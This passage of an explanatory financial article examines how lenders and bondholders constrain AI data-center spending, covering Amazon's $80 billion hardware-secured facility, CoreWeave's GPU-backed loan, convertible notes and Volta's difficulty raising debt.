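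Lenders care about the lease because the rent repays the debt. They want it to last at least as long as the loan, and the tenant to keep paying even if it no longer needs the space. They also have to check what happens if the building is finished late, since a tenant who may cancel over a delay can leave just as costs are rising. Meta can leave Hyperion every four years, so the lenders there needed a separate guarantee of the resale value.

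Collateral can greatly reduce what a weak company pays to borrow. In late November CoreWeave was seeking a $4.3 billion loan backed by chips and tied to its contract with Meta, at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). Even if the benchmark were 5%, the loan would cost 8.25%, about half the 16% yield on CoreWeave's 2032 bond earlier in the month. On $4.3 billion, the difference is about $330 million a year. The loan and the bond probably differ in maturity, and the loan's rate could have changed before the banks found enough lenders, but the gap is wide enough to give CoreWeave a strong reason to pledge whatever it can.

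### What Amazon's bondholders can enforce

At the end of 2025, Amazon had $68 billion of unsecured senior notes outstanding, with no financial covenants. A financial covenant is a promise to keep debt, or another measure of a company's financial health, within a set limit. Without one, Amazon could double its debt or spend all its cash flow on data centers without breaking its agreement with these bondholders. They can act if Amazon fails to pay them, but if they only think it is building too much, they can just sell the bonds or refuse to buy new ones.

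Some bonds include a different promise, called a negative pledge, which restricts the borrower from giving collateral to later lenders. These clauses normally have exceptions, often for loans used to pay for the collateral. Until 2024, Amazon had a credit facility secured by money its sellers owed it, so its bonds have not ruled out all secured borrowing. That facility was small, with $682 million drawn at the end of 2023, and doesn't prove that the bonds would allow $80 billion. But Amazon probably wouldn't have arranged the much larger facility it disclosed in October if its bonds prohibited it.

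### Borrowing against the hardware

Amazon can draw on the new facility at any time from early 2027 until the third quarter of 2028. The lenders will have a claim on some of the hardware Amazon buys, but the company has not said which, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)继续为AI支出输血* (2026). 中财网's *亚马逊拓展融资工具 设立最高800亿美元硬件担保融资安排* (2026) compares the arrangement to a car loan and notes that $80 billion is the most Amazon can borrow, not the amount it has already borrowed.

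A new secured loan doesn't automatically hurt existing bondholders, because the company also gets the hardware it buys with the money. The effect on bondholders depends on how much that hardware is worth if the company fails. Suppose a company with $150 billion of unsecured bonds goes bankrupt, and its property, apart from any new hardware, is worth $100 billion. The next table shows what the existing bondholders would recover if the company had also taken out an $80 billion secured loan to buy hardware.

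| How the company paid for the hardware | What the hardware fetches | Old bondholders recover, per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| It bought none | | 67 cents |
| New unsecured bonds | $40 billion | 61 cents |
| Secured loan, with a claim on the company for any shortfall | $40 billion | 53 cents |
| Secured loan, with no such claim | $40 billion | 67 cents |
| Secured loan of either kind | $80 billion | 67 cents |

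In the third row, the secured lenders take the $40 billion of hardware, then claim their shortfall from the other $40 billion alongside the ordinary creditors. The old bondholders get none of the hardware's value and have to share the rest with the secured lenders. Fast repayment of the secured loan would protect both groups, because a smaller loan leaves a smaller shortfall.

Amazon is nowhere near bankruptcy, so this danger is distant, but its potential scale is large. The $99 billion of bonds Amazon has sold in 2026 and the $68 billion from the year before total $167 billion. If Amazon drew the full $80 billion and sold no more bonds, about a third of the combined debt would be secured. Someone who bought a thirty-year Amazon bond in March 2026 could not have known this and had no say in it.

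Other companies are also using chips to raise money. SpaceX disclosed on 26 October that it had secured about $40 billion of commitments for entities run by the investment firm Apollo to buy chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, 中财网 reported. Amazon was in talks to transfer about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to a special-purpose company and rent them back, according to ServerNews' *Amazon отдаст инвесторам ИИ-чипы на $8 млрд и тут же арендует их* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Amazon would get cash for chips it already has, but its bondholders would be lending to a company that owned fewer chips and owed more rent. At the end of October 金融界 still described Amazon as having largely avoided such deals, so the talks may not have produced one by then.

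Amazon has also raised money from outside the usual group of bond buyers. In June it borrowed $17.5 billion through a bank loan led by Citigroup, days after a record C$14 billion bond sale in Canada (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon takes on $17.5B in new debt*). On 4 December it completed a $13 billion sale of convertible notes due in 2030 (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *Amazon closes a $13 billion convertible, due 2030*). The notes pay only 0.75% interest, but holders gain if Amazon's shares rise above $341.23, about 30% more than the price when Amazon set the terms. At $400 a share, a $1,000 note would be worth about $1,172.

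The convertible partly addresses Man Group's complaint that creditors share the risks of the boom without the gains. It does not impose spending discipline, because Amazon may use the money for almost any purpose, from acquisitions to capex. It also costs Amazon more than it appears to, because the company plans to spend $1.385 billion of the proceeds on contracts that offset its cost from conversion up to a share price of $524.96. Spread over the notes' life of just over three years, that spending raises the yearly cost to about 4.2% of the amount borrowed.

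### What a higher yield costs

An extra 50 basis points on the $99 billion of bonds Amazon has sold in 2026 costs $495 million a year. That is 0.2% of its planned capex of $220 billion and 0.3% of its latest yearly operating cash flow. Including June's bank loan brings the cost to about $580 million.

Amazon pays the extra interest for as long as the bonds last, so comparing one year's interest with one year's capex understates the burden. At the end of 2025, its bonds had an average of about 14 years left. If the new ones last as long, the extra interest, discounted at 5.4%, has a present value of about $4.8 billion. That is still a small addition, at 2.2% of the year's capex.

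The extra interest also adds little to what a project must earn. In the earlier example, $100 billion of data centers had to bring in $22 billion in the first year. If debt paid for 45% of the cost, roughly Amazon's share in 2026, another 50 basis points would add $225 million, or about 1%, to that target. An executive who isn't sure whether demand will grow by 20% or 40% has no reason to cancel a building because of a 1% increase. The yield on Amazon's new bonds would have to rise by about 11 percentage points for the extra interest to reach 5% of its planned capex.

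Moody's economist Mark Zandi nonetheless thinks AI could be the first part of the economy to get into trouble if interest rates stay at or above present levels for more than a quarter or two, Yicai reported. That is hard to believe of Amazon, given these figures, but much more plausible for companies that borrow most of what they spend.

Volta Infrastructure, a neocloud building its first data center, is one of those. It wanted to borrow $5 billion after raising $300 million from shareholders. Three extra percentage points of interest on that debt would cost $150 million a year, enough to use up the shareholders' money in two years.

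### Deals that became harder

Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia and Dell back AI cloud startup Volta at a $2.4bn valuation*, reported in August that Volta had lined up $5 billion of financing. Three weeks later, JPMorgan was still sounding out lenders, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout*. Banks were still marketing the debt in mid-October, when DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, pointed to the debt's high interest rates and a provision on credit ratings as signs that lenders were nervous. Such provisions commonly raise the interest rate or force early repayment if a rating falls. A week later, Hooper of Man Group said Volta had struggled to obtain finance.

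Anthropic backed the Norwegian project, but that evidently wasn't enough to reassure lenders. Volta leases the campus from a bitcoin miner, so it can presumably offer only its equipment and contracts as collateral, not the building. A company with no finished data center would struggle to borrow in most markets, so Volta's trouble is only modest evidence about the rest of the sector.

CleanSpark had a stronger customer in Meta, for which it is developing a data center. It got financing, but only after offering investors big concessions, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. In these cases lenders made borrowing slower, shorter or more expensive. The cases probably understate how often lenders refused, because a developer has no reason to announce that a bank turned it down in private.

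Banks became more careful over the autumn. At the end of August, local opposition was not slowing the biggest American lenders to data centers, but it was making them rethink how they managed the risks, according to Crosman's *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (2026). By 9 November, some banks that had been eager to fund AI deals a few weeks earlier were reluctant to finance more, even with guarantees from the best-known technology companies, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). The article cited several unnamed banking and credit sources, so it is hard to tell how many banks had changed their minds. The Korea Daily's *AI investment risk* (2026) also described banks lending less to data centers and asking for higher interest rates.

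The Dutch bank ING and the French bank Société Générale tried to sell up to $800 million of data-center debt between them, some of it tied to Oracle projects, according to Sing Tao Daily's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026). The amount is tiny next to the roughly $1 trillion of exposure that the Fed found at the largest American bank groups. Banks may also sell old loans simply to make room for new ones. But the newspaper linked these attempted sales to fears of stricter regulation after the midterm elections, which is largely a separate concern from whether AI earns a good return.

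A refusal to lend can stop a company from building if it doesn't have enough money of its own, which a higher yield can't do. 刘 reported that Morgan Stanley estimates data centers will cost $2.9 trillion worldwide between 2025 and 2028, and that the hyperscalers' own cash can cover about $1.4 trillion of it. About half of the construction therefore depends on outside financing.

There is little sign so far of a refusal on that scale. American companies in all industries sold $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, almost 30% more than a year earlier, according to Brill, citing the trade association SIFMA. Weaker AI borrowers had a very good year until the autumn. AI infrastructure accounted for 20% of new high-yield bonds in 2026, up from 5% in 2025, Yicai reported, citing Blake Huynh of Wellington Management. On 30 November, three weeks after Reuters described the banks'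 reluctance, Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG were inviting other lenders to join CoreWeave's $4.3 billion loan.

### Whether the largest companies spend less

No hyperscaler is known to have cited the cost or scarcity of finance as its reason for cutting spending plans. Microsoft's third-quarter capex fell short of forecasts, possibly because of late deliveries, but the company then sold more than $25 billion of bonds.

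Amazon's total commitments, by contrast, rose 36%, or roughly $234 billion, in three months to reach $883 billion at the end of September, 金融界 reported. They include debt and interest, leases not yet begun and orders for property and equipment. Most of those commitments came before the worst of the October sell-off, so they don't show how Amazon responded to it. More recently, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, explained the $80 billion facility by saying the company wanted responsible ways to finance a huge opportunity so that it could grow as much as possible for its customers. He said it was working with partners on how to balance some of the cash flow during the expansion. Concern about cash seems to have changed how Amazon pays for its data centers without reducing how many it wants.

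Ratings appear to work similarly. S&P's limits give a company that values its AA rating a reason to stop borrowing, but the company can also sell shares and keep building, as Meta and even Oracle have done.

Shareholders can impose a far larger penalty than bondholders. Alphabet lost more than $280 billion of market value in the hours after its third-quarter results, compared with Amazon's extra $495 million a year. Executives and employees who own shares lose money directly when the price falls. A lower price also makes selling new shares more expensive, since a company whose price has dropped by 11% must sell about 12% more of them to raise the same sum. A fall in the share price could therefore push a company to sell more bonds just when bondholders want it to borrow less. Alphabet began its €6 billion bond sale within days of its share price falling.

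Managers' own caution may be the strongest restraint, but it is the hardest to observe because companies don't announce the data centers they decide against. If Queen is right that executives expect returns of 30% or more, they will grow cautious only when those returns fail to appear, and by then many of their contracts will be binding.

Lenders could still slow the hyperscalers indirectly by refusing to lend to developers whose unfinished buildings the hyperscalers have promised to lease. Goldman Sachs expects the hyperscalers to sell $420 billion of bonds in 2027, over 60% more than its estimate for 2026, according to 刘. Bond sales could be higher still if the hyperscalers had to pay for those buildings themselves.
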